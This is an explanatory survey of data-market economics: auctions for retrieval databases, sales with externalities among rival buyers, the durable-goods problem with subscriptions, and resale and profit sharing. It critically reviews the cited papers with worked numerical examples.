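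A simple greedy method avoids most of this work. The platform takes the features one by one and gives each to the buyer that gains most from it, given what that buyer already has. Lehmann and colleagues proved that this achieves at least half of the best possible welfare if returns diminish. A step that adds a gain of $p$ reduces the welfare that later steps can add by at most $2p$, because another buyer may have gained up to $p$ from the feature and the winner's later gains shrink by up to $p$. In the example, the method reaches 10 if it starts with X and 9 if it starts with Y. If features can be complements, the best known methods guarantee only about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the best possible welfare with $m$ features, or roughly a tenth with 100.

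But honest bidding may not be a firm's best policy under a greedy method. Lehmann and colleagues give an example with features $a$ and $b$, where one firm's values are 10, 6 and 11 for $a$, $b$ and both. If a second firm's values are 11, 10 and 18, the greedy method gives it both features. If they are 9, 10 and 19, it gets only $b$. So the second firm gets $a$ when adding it to $b$ is worth 8, but not when adding it is worth 9. To make honest bidding best, the platform would need to charge at most 8 extra for $a$ in the first case and at least 9 in the second. But the cases differ only in the second firm's own report, and the extra charge can't depend on that report if bidding is to be honest.

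Researchers usually call a rule truthful if honest bidding is best as long as the other bidders also follow the rules. Qiu studies a stricter standard, under which honesty must be best even if the others bid nonsense or react to earlier messages. Under that standard, no rule that uses no randomness, never pays bidders and needs only a manageable amount of communication can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best welfare as the number of features grows. This is true even for gross substitutes, where VCG finds the best assignment under the usual standard. The proven loss grows roughly with the seventh root of the number of features, so it doubles when there are about 128 times as many features. For two bidders with diminishing returns, Qiu gives a rule that meets the stricter standard and achieves at least 61.8% of the best welfare. It hands out some features at random and auctions the rest.

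### An auction for retrieval databases

Chatbots increasingly look up documents in a database and cite them in their answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. In *Data Auctions for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), Han, Esmaeili and colleagues designed an auction for such databases in which each document goes to at most one buyer. They argue that exclusivity lets the seller trace a leaked document to the one company that had it, and that companies may pay more for an advantage over their competitors.

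In Han and colleagues' model, a buyer values the topics that its documents cover. A document covers itself and any others that are similar enough, so one report on an election can stand in for several. They assume that the seller can work out which topics each buyer cares about by querying the buyer's chatbot. The only thing the seller doesn't know is how much money full coverage is worth to the buyer. Because only that number is unknown, the seller can use the same kind of payment rule as in accuracy pricing, as long as a higher bid never reduces a buyer's coverage.

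The auction first solves an easier problem, in which the seller can split a document between buyers. It then gives each whole document to one buyer at random, using the fractions as probabilities. If a buyer needs only one of $k$ similar articles and the first step gives it $1/k$ of each, the buyer gets at least one with probability $1 - (1 - 1/k)^k$, which is 75% for two articles and never falls below $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%. The method achieves at least 63% of the best possible total value on average.

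However, a higher bid can lead to less coverage, both under this method and under a greedy one. Take three articles in a row, where each covers itself and its neighbors, and three companies that value full coverage at 100, 75 and 55. (Han and colleagues use the equivalent of 50 for the third company, which leaves a tie in the last step.) If the greedy method assigns the articles from left to right, the first company wins only the left one, which gives it two-thirds coverage. If it had bid 70, it would have lost the left article but won the middle one, which covers all three.

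Han and colleagues fix this with a step they call data burning. After the random assignment, the seller randomly cancels some buyers' entire deliveries, with probabilities set so that each buyer's expected coverage is exactly 63% of its first-step coverage. Raising a bid never lowers a buyer's first-step coverage, so it never lowers the final expected coverage either, and buyers do best by bidding honestly.

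They present burning as having no downside, since the 63% guarantee stays the same, but in their experiments it greatly reduced welfare. They tested the auction on 11,314 newsgroup posts and 50,000 images, with three buyers whose values they drew at random. Without burning, the method reached 99.5% and 99.8% of an upper limit on the best welfare, and the greedy method reached about 99%. With burning, it reached 63% on both, so a buyer had roughly a 37% chance of getting nothing. A seller could burn much less if it could show that, for its own database, the random assignment preserves, say, 95% of each buyer's first-step coverage whatever the bids.

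The experiments also don't measure how much welfare exclusivity loses, because the upper limit they use already assumes one buyer per document. The value function includes neither of the reasons for exclusivity, so by this measure the seller would do better to give every buyer the whole database. Exclusive documents may not give a company much of an advantage either. If two articles report the same news, the assignment with the greatest welfare tends to give them to different companies, because the second article adds nothing for a company that has the first. Both companies' chatbots can then answer the same questions.

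## Limiting sales to protect buyers from their rivals

*Towards Data Auctions with Externalities* (Agarwal, Dahleh and colleagues, 2024) presents an auction that accounts for the advantage exclusive data gives a company over its competitors, which Han and colleagues' auction does not measure. Buyers state what the data is worth to them and how much they would lose if their rivals had it. The seller may then turn some buyers away, even though their copies would cost nothing to make.

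A seller can sometimes earn more by limiting who gets its data, because firms buy data partly to compete with each other. A phone maker that learns which features customers want can take sales from another phone maker. The second company will pay for the same data, and it will also pay to keep the first from getting it. A seller that offers copies to everyone can't charge for keeping the data from a rival.

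### What each buyer gains and loses

The model puts each buyer's accuracy gain on a scale from 0, with no new data, to 1, with everything the seller has. If $x_i$ is buyer $i$'s gain, the outcome is worth

$$v_i x_i - \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ij}\, x_j$$

to it. Here $v_i$ is what the full gain is worth to buyer $i$, and $h_{ij}$ is what buyer $i$ loses when buyer $j$ has the full gain. A rival with half the gain does half the harm. A firm suffers this harm whether or not it has the data itself, unlike in the earlier example of the logistics company and its competitors, where only firms with a copy lost anything.

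Agarwal and colleagues derive this formula exactly from a market where two phone makers keep prices fixed and use data to improve their phones. They also show that it holds approximately, for small improvements, in a market where two firms choose how much to produce.

Suppose firm A values the data at 10 and firm B at 6. A's purchase costs B 4, and B's purchase costs A 7. Before any payments, the outcomes are:

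| Who gets the data | Value to A | Value to B | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| B only | −7 | 6 | −1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If the seller posts a price of 6, both firms buy. A copy is worth 10 to A and 6 to B whatever the other firm does, because neither can avoid the harm from its rival's purchase. After paying, A has a net payoff of −3 and B has −4. Both would have been better off if the data had never been for sale, but neither gains by refusing to buy on its own.

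### When to turn a buyer away

Each firm's data appears in the total twice, once as its own gain and once as a loss to its rivals. Collecting these terms firm by firm gives

$$\text{welfare} = \sum_i x_i \Bigl(v_i - \sum_{j \ne i} h_{ji}\Bigr).$$

The bracket is the buyer's value minus all the harm that selling to that buyer causes. If it is positive, more data for the buyer always raises welfare, so the buyer should get all of the data. If it is negative, the buyer should get none. A data seller can decide about each buyer separately, whereas a truck seller would have to compare buyers because only one can have the truck.

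A's bracket is 10 − 4 = 6, and B's is 6 − 7 = −1, so the seller should sell only to A. The rule never requires degrading the data, so the seller doesn't need to know how a given set of records would affect each buyer's accuracy.

Under VCG payments, each buyer pays for the loss it causes the others. Honest reporting is then each buyer's best strategy, provided buyers know the harm they suffer. Without A, the seller would sell to B, and B would gain 6. With A, the seller sells only to A, and B loses 4. A therefore pays 10, which is 4 for the harm to B and 6 for the gain B misses.

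The 6 is set as in a second-price auction. A would have blocked the sale by reporting any loss above 6, so it pays 6 rather than the 7 it saves. Likewise, A had to report its own value as at least 4 to win the data.

A ends up with 10 − 10 = 0, but if it had stayed out, B would have bought the data and A would have lost 7. B pays nothing and still loses 4, as it would have if it had stayed out. Voluntary participation therefore guarantees less here than in an ordinary auction. A buyer does no worse by bidding than by staying out, but it may do worse than if there had been no auction. *Multidimensional Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities* explains that buyers generally can't escape the harm by refusing to take part, so what they get by staying out depends on what the seller does without them.

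### Earning more by selling less

A seller that knows all four numbers in the example can earn more by selling only to A than by selling to both firms. If it sells to both at separate prices, it can collect 10 from A and 6 from B, or 16 in total. If it sells only to A, it can charge 10 for the data and another 7 for turning B away, or 17 in total. This leaves A at −7, the same as if A had refused the offer and the seller had served B.

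A seller rarely knows its customers that well. Suppose it knows only how likely different values are. Let $F(p)$ be the chance that a buyer's value is at most $p$, and let $f(p)$ be the probability density there. If the seller lowers its price slightly from $p$, some buyers with values just under $p$ now buy, and each pays about $p$. The seller also loses the amount of the price cut on every sale it would have made anyway, and such sales have probability $1 - F(p)$. For each extra sale, the cut brings in

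$$\phi(p) = p - \frac{1 - F(p)}{f(p)}.$$

In Li and colleagues' formula, $\phi(v)$ is the virtual value, the extra revenue from serving buyers with value $v$. If values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20, the virtual value is $2v - 20$. Serving a buyer with a value of 12 adds 4 to revenue, and serving one with a value of 8 subtracts 4, so the best price is 10, where the virtual value is zero.

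A can also pay the seller not to sell to B, and that promise is worth the loss A would suffer from the sale. A's virtual loss is calculated with the same formula as a virtual value, but using the distribution of losses. To maximize revenue, the seller should sell to a buyer if the buyer's virtual value is at least the sum of its rivals' virtual losses from the sale.

Agarwal and colleagues print a different formula for losses, $h + F(h)/f(h)$, which does not fit their own payment rule. In their two-buyer illustration, a buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 3, and the loss it causes its rival anything from 0 to 2. With the printed formula, the seller sells to a buyer only if its value exceeds its rival's loss by at least 1.5, and earns 0.56 on average from that buyer's purchase and its rival's payments to block it. Posting a price of 1.5 and selling no protection would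 earn 0.75. Applying the formula for virtual values to losses lowers the required margin to 0.5 and raises average revenue to 0.86. Their result for buyers whose losses are a fixed multiple of their values already uses this form.

A seller can earn more by selling to fewer firms. Suppose a firm's value $v$ for the data is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20, and everybody knows how much its purchase would harm its rivals. The seller sells to the firm if $2v - 20$ is at least as large as that harm. If any rival refuses to pay, the seller sells to every other firm.

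| Harm to rivals | Lowest value that gets the data | Chance of a sale | Average revenue from the copy | Average revenue from rivals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50% | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 4 | 12 | 40% | 4.80 | 2.40 | 7.20 |
| 10 | 15 | 25% | 3.75 | 7.50 | 11.25 |
| 20 | none | 0% | 0 | 20.00 | 20.00 |

In the last row, the seller delivers no data and earns four times as much as it would from harmless data. Nobody's predictions improve, so the whole 20 comes out of profits the rivals already had. If the seller charged only for copies of the data, its revenue would fall as the harm rose.

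The idea is older than data markets. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996), in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons*, studied the sale of a single object whose owner can harm those who fail to buy it, where the amount of harm depends on who the owner is. They found that the seller can also collect payments from buyers who don't get the object, and that the seller does best by selling nothing if the harm is much larger than the profit from owning the object. *Money for nothing* extends this to several identical items. With enough buyers, the seller can keep all the items and still get paid by buyers who want to avoid the harm.

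### Buyers who know the harm they suffer, or the harm they cause

The best auction depends on which buyer knows more about the harm a sale would cause. In the phone example, A's loss from B's purchase depends on how many customers switch to B and how much profit A made from each. If only A knows its production costs, A knows best how much it would lose. If A's costs are public but B has secretly planned a large advertising campaign, B knows best how many customers would switch.

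When buyers know only the harm they *cause*, the seller can't use their reports. Suppose A values the data at 10, and A's purchase harms B by either 4 or 14 with equal chance. Only A knows which. Ideally, the seller would serve A only when the harm is 4. But A's payoff doesn't depend on B's loss, so A would report 4 even when the harm is 14. The seller has to use the average harm of 9 and always serve A, for an average welfare of 1, compared with 3 under the ideal rule. Agarwal and colleagues prove that this problem is general and that no rule in this setting can maximize welfare in every case.

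But revenue is easy to maximize if the seller ignores the reports. The seller decides whether to sell to each buyer by comparing the buyer's virtual value with the average harm that a buyer with that value causes. Each buyer that gets the data pays a fixed price for it. Every buyer, with or without the data, also pays an amount equal to the harm it can expect to avoid because the seller turns away some of its rivals. No honest, voluntary auction earns more if virtual value minus average harm never falls as the buyer's value rises.

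The seller needs to know the distribution of values, but Agarwal and colleagues describe how it could learn the best thresholds by repeating the sale and observing only who accepts. Their method requires that the seller already know the average harms and that buyers not refuse good offers to get better ones later.

When buyers know the harm they *suffer*, the VCG auction maximizes welfare, because each report now concerns the buyer's own payoff. Maximizing revenue becomes much harder, because each buyer is now a customer for several products: its own copy of the data, and a separate promise to limit sales to each rival. Finding the best way to sell several products to one customer is known to be difficult, even when the customer's value for a bundle is the sum of its values for the products in it. Agarwal and colleagues prove that maximizing revenue here is at least as hard.

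Suppose B and C have no use for the data, and A would lose either 1 or 2 for each of them that has it, with equal chance and independently. The seller can offer A a promise not to sell to B and another not to sell to C. If it prices them separately, it earns an average of 1 from each whether it charges 1 or 2, for a total of 2. If it sells them only as a package for 3, A buys unless both losses are 1, so the seller makes the sale three quarters of the time and earns 2.25 on average. In other cases the seller's best offer includes lotteries, sometimes infinitely many.

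To get around this, Agarwal and colleagues consider only auctions where the decision to serve a buyer depends on that buyer's value and the losses it would cause. The revenue rule with virtual losses is the best of these. The restriction rules out packages, which costs the seller 11% of its revenue in the example.

An earlier version of their paper mistakenly presented the restricted auction as the best one overall, which the published version corrects. The mistake may also affect *Auctions of digital goods with externalities* (Rui, 2020), a thesis on the same model that one of the paper's authors wrote before the correction. The thesis extends the auctions to several datasets and shows that selling each one separately earns a guaranteed fraction of the best revenue. This guarantee relies on the revenue-maximizing auction for a single dataset. The thesis also finds that the seller can maximize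 welfare by running a separate VCG auction for each dataset, which doesn't depend on the revenue-maximizing auction.

If both A and B know how much A would lose if B bought the data, the seller can ask both and impose a large fine if their answers differ. Truthful answers are then an equilibrium, but so are false answers that match.

### Buyers that tolerate a few rivals

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Strategy-Proof Data Auctions with Negative Externalities*, model competition in a way that firms may find easier to report. Each buyer states what the data is worth to it, names its competitors and says how many of them it can tolerate having the same data. If more competitors than that get the data, it becomes worthless to the buyer; otherwise it keeps its full value. Firms without the data lose nothing when rivals get it, so the seller can't charge them to avoid harm.

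If every firm competes with every other, the best allocation is easy to find. The seller considers each possible number of winners $m$, takes the $m$ highest-value buyers that can tolerate $m - 1$ rivals, and keeps the group with the highest total value. Suppose four firms report the following:

| Firm | Value | Rivals it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 |

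Selling to A alone gives a total value of 10, and selling to B and C gives 11. Only C and D can tolerate two rivals, and together they give 9. The seller therefore serves B and C, although A has the highest individual value. VCG payments work here because the seller has found the exact best allocation. Without B, the best total would be 10, from selling to A alone. With B, C gets 5, so B pays the difference of 5. By the same calculation, C pays 4, and the seller earns 9.

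In most industries, each firm competes with only some of the others, which makes finding the best allocation NP-hard. Wang and colleagues propose going through the buyers from the highest value to the lowest and accepting each one unless that would exceed its own tolerance or that of a buyer already accepted. Each winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won. They prove that reporting honestly is each buyer's best strategy and that the total value is at least $1/d$ of the best possible, where $d$ is the largest number of competitors any buyer has.

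That guarantee is weak when one firm competes with many others. Suppose a national retailer values the data at 10 and tolerates no rival having it. The retailer competes with five local chains, which don't compete with each other and each value the data at 9. The method serves the retailer first and then has to reject all five chains, so the total value is 10, when serving the chains instead would have given 45.

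### What the auctions take for granted

The rule of serving a buyer fully or not at all depends on harm being linear. In the model, B's purchase harms A by 7 whether or not A has the data. Hossain and Chen also consider harm that depends on both firms' purchases, which seems more realistic in many markets because, for example, having the data may help a firm defend itself. Suppose A and B lose only 2 each when both have the data. Serving both gives welfare of 10 + 6 − 4 = 12, while following the rule would still exclude B and give welfare of 6.

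In other markets, the harm falls mainly on firms that have the data, as with hedge funds that trade on the same signal. The seller can still charge a fund for exclusivity, but it can't collect from funds that buy nothing, because it has nothing to threaten them with. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that some buyers benefit from their rivals' data, as banks do when they share fraud records.

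Buyers may struggle to say how much they would lose if a rival bought the data. In an auction with 50 firms, each would have to report what the data is worth to it and 49 separate losses, one for each other firm. A phone maker would need to estimate how many customers it would lose to each competitor whose predictions improved. As far as Agarwal and colleagues know, existing marketplaces mostly use menus and subscriptions, so there is little evidence on how well firms could estimate these losses.

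The seller also has to keep its promise not to sell to B. Once A has paid 17, B would still pay up to 6 for a copy. If A expects the seller to accept, A will pay at most 10. Whether a seller can keep such a promise depends largely on its control over the data. The seller's threat to serve all of A's rivals if A refuses to pay must also be credible. The seller might earn more by turning some of those rivals away and charging the others for that, and a buyer that expects this has less reason to pay.

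Agarwal and colleagues check only that no firm gains by leaving on its own, but buyers could also resist together. In the version where the seller earns 17, A ends up at −7 and B at −4. If both refuse to bid, neither gets the data and both end up at 0. The seller could break the boycott by offering A the data for 9, since A would then gain 1 by bidding. This fits a result in the 1994 working-paper version of Jehiel and colleagues' article, where groups of buyers can't upset the seller's plan unless they can pay each other.

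The seller is charging one firm to withhold an input from its competitor, which resembles the exclusionary agreements that competition authorities investigate. The model's welfare total also leaves out the firms' customers. A loses 7 when B buys because people switch to B's better phones, and those people presumably gain from switching. Turning B away raises the total for the two firms and the seller from 5 to 6, but if those customers would have gained more than 1, society as a whole is worse off.

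## Renting access instead of selling copies

A firm will pay little for exclusivity if it expects the seller to supply its rival later. Liu and colleagues argue that the same expectation lowers prices in ordinary data sales, because even a seller with no rivals competes with its own later sales. They find that the seller can mostly solve this problem by renting out access.

### Coase's argument about durable goods

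Coase (1972) argued in *Durability and Monopoly* that a supplier owning the entire stock of a good that never wears out, such as all the land in a country, would charge the competitive price, as if it had no monopoly.

Suppose ten people each want one plot of land, and they value a plot at 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. The plots cost the owner nothing. The most the owner can earn at a single price is 30, by selling to five people at 6. But once those five have paid, the owner can earn another 9 by selling to three more people at 3, without losing anything on the plots already sold. Buyers can see this coming, so even the person who values a plot at 10 would rather wait and pay 3 than pay 6 now. If the owner can change its price quickly, buyers lose almost nothing by waiting, so the owner has to start near the price at which it would end.

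The Fraser Institute's *Problems of Monopoly* (2023) lists several solutions Coase suggested. The owner could lease the plots instead of selling them. If it later lowered the rent, every tenant could cancel its lease and sign a new one at the lower rate, so the owner would lose income from existing tenants. The owner could also offer a money-back guarantee, make the good less durable, or commit to a production schedule.

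### What data adds

Like a land buyer, a data buyer may worry that the price will fall, but may also be harmed when rivals buy the same data, for example when competitors call the same sales leads. The harm depends on how buyers use the data. Liu and colleagues point out that a weather forecast doesn't become less useful when more people use it to decide whether to carry umbrellas, but it loses value if it is the basis of a trading strategy that others copy.

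A seller's promises are also harder to enforce when the product is data. A seller that has agreed not to sell a dataset again can rename it, combine some of its columns or add a little noise, and then sell something that works almost as well. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* makes a similar point about how hard it is to tell whether two datasets are functionally the same. Coase's money-back guarantee is hard to enforce for the same reason, because the buyer would have to show that the seller had sold the same data for less. And if a seller breaks its promise to many buyers, each would prefer that another buyer pay for the lawsuit.

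### A seller that can't promise to stop

In Liu and colleagues' model, firms are randomly paired each period, and the two firms in a pair sell identical products. Data lowers a firm's production costs. If both firms have the data, or neither does, their costs are equal and they undercut each other until neither makes a profit. A firm profits only when it has the data and its opponent doesn't, so a copy becomes less valuable as more firms get one.

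Suppose there are 100 firms, and a firm with the data earns \$10,000 in any year when its opponent lacks it. If 50 firms have the data, each expects to earn \$5,000 a year. If everyone values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, a permanent income of \$5,000 a year is worth \$50,000. A monopolist that could promise to stop at 50 copies would earn \$2.5 million, and no other number would earn more.

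Once it has sold those 50 copies, however, it could sell one more for up to \$49,000. That sale would reduce the value of each earlier copy by \$1,000, or \$50,000 in total, but the earlier buyers would bear the loss. Liu and colleagues prove that a seller unable to commit keeps selling. Each year it supplies a fixed fraction, $1-\delta$, of the firms that still lack the data, where

$$\delta = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

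and $\gamma$ is what the seller thinks a dollar next year is worth today. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the fraction is 24%, and the market develops like this:

| Year | Firms with the data | Price of a permanent copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | \$24,000 |
| 2 | 42 | \$18,300 |
| 3 | 56 | \$13,900 |
| 5 | 75 | \$8,000 |
| 10 | 94 | \$2,000 |

The first 24 buyers would each pay \$76,000 if they could be sure that nobody else would ever get the data. They pay less than a third of that because they correctly expect the later sales shown in the table. The seller earns a total of \$1.2 million in today's money, or 48% of what it could earn by committing to 50 copies. The loss is larger when future income is discounted less, because more of a copy's value then comes from years when other firms will also have the data. If a dollar next year is worth 99 cents today, the seller earns 18% of the commitment revenue,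 and if it is worth 50 cents, the seller earns 83%.

### Why a subscription changes the incentive

Suppose the seller charges for access one year at a time. With 50 subscribers it can charge \$5,000 each and collect \$250,000 a year. Adding a 51st lowers the value of a year's access to \$4,900 for everybody, and revenue falls to \$249,900. The seller now bears the loss that an extra subscriber causes, so it stops at 50 without having to promise anything. Over time it earns the full \$2.5 million, less the cost of setting up the service.

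This works only if customers can see how many subscribers there are, which the model assumes. Access must also end when payment does. A subscriber that can download the whole dataset and keep using it after canceling has in effect bought a copy. Renting works better for data that the seller constantly updates, because an old download is soon out of date.

Some sellers do better with outright sales, because a subscription brings in money slowly. Suppose the seller is so short of cash that it values a dollar next year at only 50 cents, while its customers value it at 90. Selling copies then earns it about \$620,000 in today's money, and subscriptions earn \$500,000 before set-up costs. Outright sales also suit data that quickly loses its usefulness, because early buyers lose less when later copies are sold and there is less revenue to cover the cost of a subscription service.

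### Who benefits from the seller's restraint

Liu and colleagues argue that consumers may gain when a monopolist holds back the supply of data, because a seller that expects to earn more invests in better data, which lowers the production costs of the firms that use it. Economists usually expect such restrictions to hurt buyers.

With the discount rate unchanged, if a 1% price cut raises a product's sales by 2%, a subscription seller in the model invests until its data cuts production costs by 86%, while an outright seller stops at 77%. Fewer firms have the data under subscription, but consumers still end up about 8% better off over time. (The paper's formula gives 17% because it starts outright sales a period later than subscriptions.) If a 1% price cut instead raises sales by 5%, the better data no longer makes up for fewer firms having it, and consumers do about 13% better with outright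 sales.

The result therefore depends on how strongly shoppers respond to prices and how much the seller can improve its data by spending more. For the shops that count their visitors anyway, extra revenue would do little to improve the data, and consumers would mostly lose from the restriction.

### Negotiating with a single buyer

The damage in this model comes from competition among many buyers. *Selling Consumer Data under Limited Commitment* (Li, 2025) studies a broker that negotiates with one buyer and can always make a new offer after a rejection. Commercial platforms such as AWS Data Exchange allow private offers of this kind.

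Suppose a broker has the profiles of four consumers, who would pay 10, 8, 5 and 4 for a product. With their profiles, a producer can charge each consumer exactly that amount. All four profiles are worth 15 to a producer with a unit cost of 3. A producer with a unit cost of 6 can profitably serve only the top two consumers, whose profiles are worth 6 to it. The broker doesn't know which producer it faces, but if it can offer a menu, it can list all four profiles for 9 and the top two for 6. The low-cost producer gains 6 from either option, so it is willing to take the larger set, and the high-cost producer takes the smaller one. Both types buy at once, so the broker has no reason to return with a lower price. Li proves that with menus like this, the broker loses nothing by being unable to commit to future prices.

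If the broker can make only one offer at a time, the result depends on which offer the buyer expects next. Suppose the broker would follow a rejection by offering the top two profiles for 6. The low-cost producer would gain 6 by waiting, so it will pay at most 9 today for all four. If the broker would instead offer all four for 6 after a rejection, the low-cost producer would gain 9 by waiting, so it will pay at most 6 today. The high-cost producer would accept either later offer, so the broker could credibly make either one.

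Li finds that if both sides are patient, the broker's revenue can fall anywhere between what the best single offer and the best menu would earn. A broker with a reputation for sticking to its pattern of offers can get close to the top of that range. But this doesn't solve the problem in Liu and colleagues' model, because Li's model has only one buyer, who has no later copies to worry about.

### What sellers offer on Datarade

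Liu and colleagues collected listings for 3,206 data products from 445 providers on Datarade, an online marketplace based in Germany. Many of the products were company records and business contact lists. Buyers could pay a one-time fee for 64% of the products and license 81% by the month or year. About half of the products came with both options, 31% only with a license and 14% only with a one-time purchase. These shares depend on the sample and the definitions. An earlier version of the paper covered more than 3,600 products and found a one-time fee for 46% and subscription or usage-based pricing for over 90%.

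They then compared products within the same data category. The table shows the associated change, in percentage points, in the chance that a provider offers each option.

| Difference between products | One-time purchase | License |
|---|---|---|
| Provider has had two rounds of venture funding, not one | −6.5 | +3.7 |
| Provider is twice as old | −2.2 | +1.4 |
| Likely buyers compete more closely (one step on a ten-step scale) | −1.4 | +1.0 |
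| Data loses its value unusually fast | +17.1 | −10.7 |

All of these fit the model. Older and better-funded providers can presumably wait longer for their money, and closely competing buyers have more to fear from later copies. The amount of funding matters much less than the number of rounds. When the total doubles, the change is only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

Funding and age vary only between the 445 providers, but the regressions treat each of the 3,206 products as a separate observation, so the estimates for funding and age are probably less precise than reported. Most providers had no venture funding. Since the logarithm of zero is undefined, the regression must have adjusted the number of funding rounds somehow, and the 6.5 points may reflect the difference between having no rounds and having one. The row on data that loses its value covers only 709 products because Liu and colleagues excluded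 data that providers update at least daily.

The third row of the table, which the paper calls market size, measures how few industries the likely buyers come from. Liu and colleagues infer this by comparing product descriptions with companies' annual reports. The measure is a reasonable guide to whether buyers compete, but it doesn't show how many buyers there are.

Liu and colleagues say that these results don't establish causes. Investors may push startups toward subscriptions because they like steady revenue, and older firms may have the staff to run a subscription service. Listings also show what providers offer, not what customers buy or, usually, what they pay. Above all, they don't show whether providers limit the number of subscribers, which is how subscriptions protect prices in the model. A provider that licenses its data to everyone who asks looks the same on Datarade as one that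 stops at 50 subscribers.

Liu and colleagues also infer from the 81% that at least half of data providers have significant power to earn monopoly profits. The half of products offered both by license and as permanent copies are weak evidence for this, because subscribers know that competitors can still buy permanent copies. The 31% offered only by license fit the theory better. The inference is also hard to reconcile with their advice that competition authorities should be less active because data monopolists have little power. If most providers can restore that power by renting, the advice applies mainly to the ones that can't.

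They also found that between funding rounds, the valuations of startups that sell data grow less than half as fast as those of the average startup in their sample. They expected this, since each new customer makes the product worth less to the next. But data sellers could grow slowly for many other reasons, such as the cost of collecting more data.

### When buyers can sell copies too

Liu and colleagues assume that buyers don't resell, because most data contracts forbid it. But a contract is useful only if the seller can detect a breach. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that the original producer has to worry about resale as soon as it sells a copy. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) concludes that sellers can't separate pricing from the rules and technology that keep other people out.

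If those protections fail, the seller can earn very little. *Reselling Information* (Ali, Chen-Zion and Lillethun, 2020) models a seller whose information is worth 1 to each of two buyers. Any two of them can trade, and they split the gain from each deal equally. Without resale, each buyer pays 1/2 and the seller earns 1 in total.

When there are two buyers and resale is allowed, the first to get the information becomes a second seller. The remaining buyer can turn down either seller and soon meet the other, so the price falls to almost zero. Both buyers would therefore rather be second, and since neither will pay to be first, the original seller earns nothing.

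The seller can do better by refusing to sell to buyer 2 until buyer 1 has bought. Buyer 1 then has no cheaper source to wait for, so it pays 1/2. The refusal is credible because the seller and buyer 2 gain more together by waiting. An immediate sale would give them a joint gain of 1. If they wait, the seller collects 1/2 from buyer 1 and buyer 2 later gets information worth 1 almost for free, for a joint gain of about 3/2. But Ali and colleagues prove that the seller can earn a substantial price from at most one buyer, however many there are.

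In one model, a seller can also protect its revenue from resale without a contract. With two buyers, it creates a token with no value of its own and promises only to sell the information first to the buyer who doesn't hold it. That buyer pays 1/2, while the token holder buys second and pays almost nothing. Holding the token is therefore worth 1/2, so the seller can charge that much for it and earn 1 in total, as much as without resale. With ten buyers, it sells nine tokens before releasing any information. In practice, a seller might achieve something similar by splitting its data into pieces that are useful only together and charging for each piece.

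Ali and colleagues leave out the harm a buyer suffers when rivals also buy the data, which might discourage buyers from reselling. They cite earlier work by Shigeo Muto that finds this effect. Its strength depends on the number of competitors. In the example with 100 firms, a firm that resells when 50 have the data could charge almost \$49,000, while its own copy would lose only \$1,000 in value. If just two firms competed, reselling would make the reseller's own copy worthless.

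### Giving the original seller a share of later sales

Another approach is to allow resale and give earlier sellers part of the proceeds. *Incentivizing Data Trading via Profit Reallocation* (Ma, Xin and colleagues, 2026) studies data that passes along a chain, with each buyer processing it and selling the result to the next. A platform divides each payment among the sellers up to that point by a rule it fixes in advance. Under an older scheme called TBDS, for example, each seller after the first keeps a fixed share of what it receives and passes the rest to the seller before it. If sellers pass on 30%, a payment of 100 at the third sale gives 70 to the direct seller, 21 to the one before and 9 to the original source.

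Upstream sellers can get some of the value of later resales, because a buyer that expects to resell will pay more to begin with. This holds even in the model of Ma and colleagues, who say that upstream sellers get none of it. But the original seller has to guess how much more the buyer will pay. Suppose a hospital sells patient records to a firm that cleans them and resells them to a drug company. The records are equally likely to be worth 2 to the firm and 6 on resale, or 5 to the firm and 15 on resale, and only the firm knows which. It would pay up to 8 in the first case and up to 20 in the second. The hospital earns 8 if it charges 8 and an average of 10 if it charges 20, so it charges 20, and half the time there is no sale.

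If the hospital gets half of the resale revenue, the firm will pay at most either 5 or 12.5 up front. By charging 5, the hospital always sells and earns an average of 10.25, made up of the 5 up front and 5.25 from resales. If it charged 12.5, it would earn an average of 10. The average total gain from the data rises from 10 to 14. Sharing helps because the hospital learns from the resale price what it couldn't find out in advance.

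Ma and colleagues prove that any such sharing rule leads to at least as many trades as no sharing, and at least as much welfare if the platform keeps nothing. The proof assumes that data is always worth more to a buyer than it costs to process, and that values further down the chain scale in proportion to earlier ones. In simulated chains of five sales, equal sharing raised the number of trades by 120% and welfare by 50.4% on average across four sets of made-up values. In the set that broke both assumptions, the gains were only about 14% for trades and 12% for welfare.

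*Profit Reallocation Mechanisms in Tree-based Data Trading* (Ma, Xin and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to buyers that each resell to several customers. In one example, a buyer that loses 1 by processing the data still pays 1 for it, because it receives 2.5 as its share of a later sale.

In both papers, however, each buyer can get the data from only one seller. This rules out the competition in Ali and colleagues' model, where the drug company could buy from either the hospital or the cleaning firm and prices fall to zero. Sharing rules therefore look most promising when each reseller turns the data into a distinct product, because reselling plain copies may leave little revenue to share.

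The platform must also see every sale. A firm that owes the hospital half of its resale revenue has a reason to sell outside the platform, or to report a low price and collect the rest separately. Ma and colleagues consider collusion unlikely because traders on a platform seldom know each other, and they leave both collusion and fake accounts to future work. But a firm and its regular customer know each other, and they could split what they save by underpaying the hospital.

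## Spreading data widely through ownership rules and exchange

Subscriptions, limited sales and resale royalties protect a seller's income by controlling who gets the data. Since an extra user costs nothing, Jones and Tonetti instead ask which rules would bring data into wide use while still respecting people's wish for privacy. Their essay *Consumers should own their data* gives the example of software that reads medical scans, which does worse when trained on one hospital's patients than on the whole country's.

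### Firms that hoard and customers who sell

In the model, every purchase produces a record that helps the seller improve its product and would help other firms too. In the United States, the seller usually owns this record. Selling its records earns the firm money but makes it more likely that a competitor will learn enough to take over its product line. In the main example, a firm that sold all its records would face a 20% chance of this each year, and one that sold half would face a 5% chance. A takeover harms the firm's owners much more than it harms society, because the new firm goes on making the product. Firms therefore sell far less data than would be best for society.

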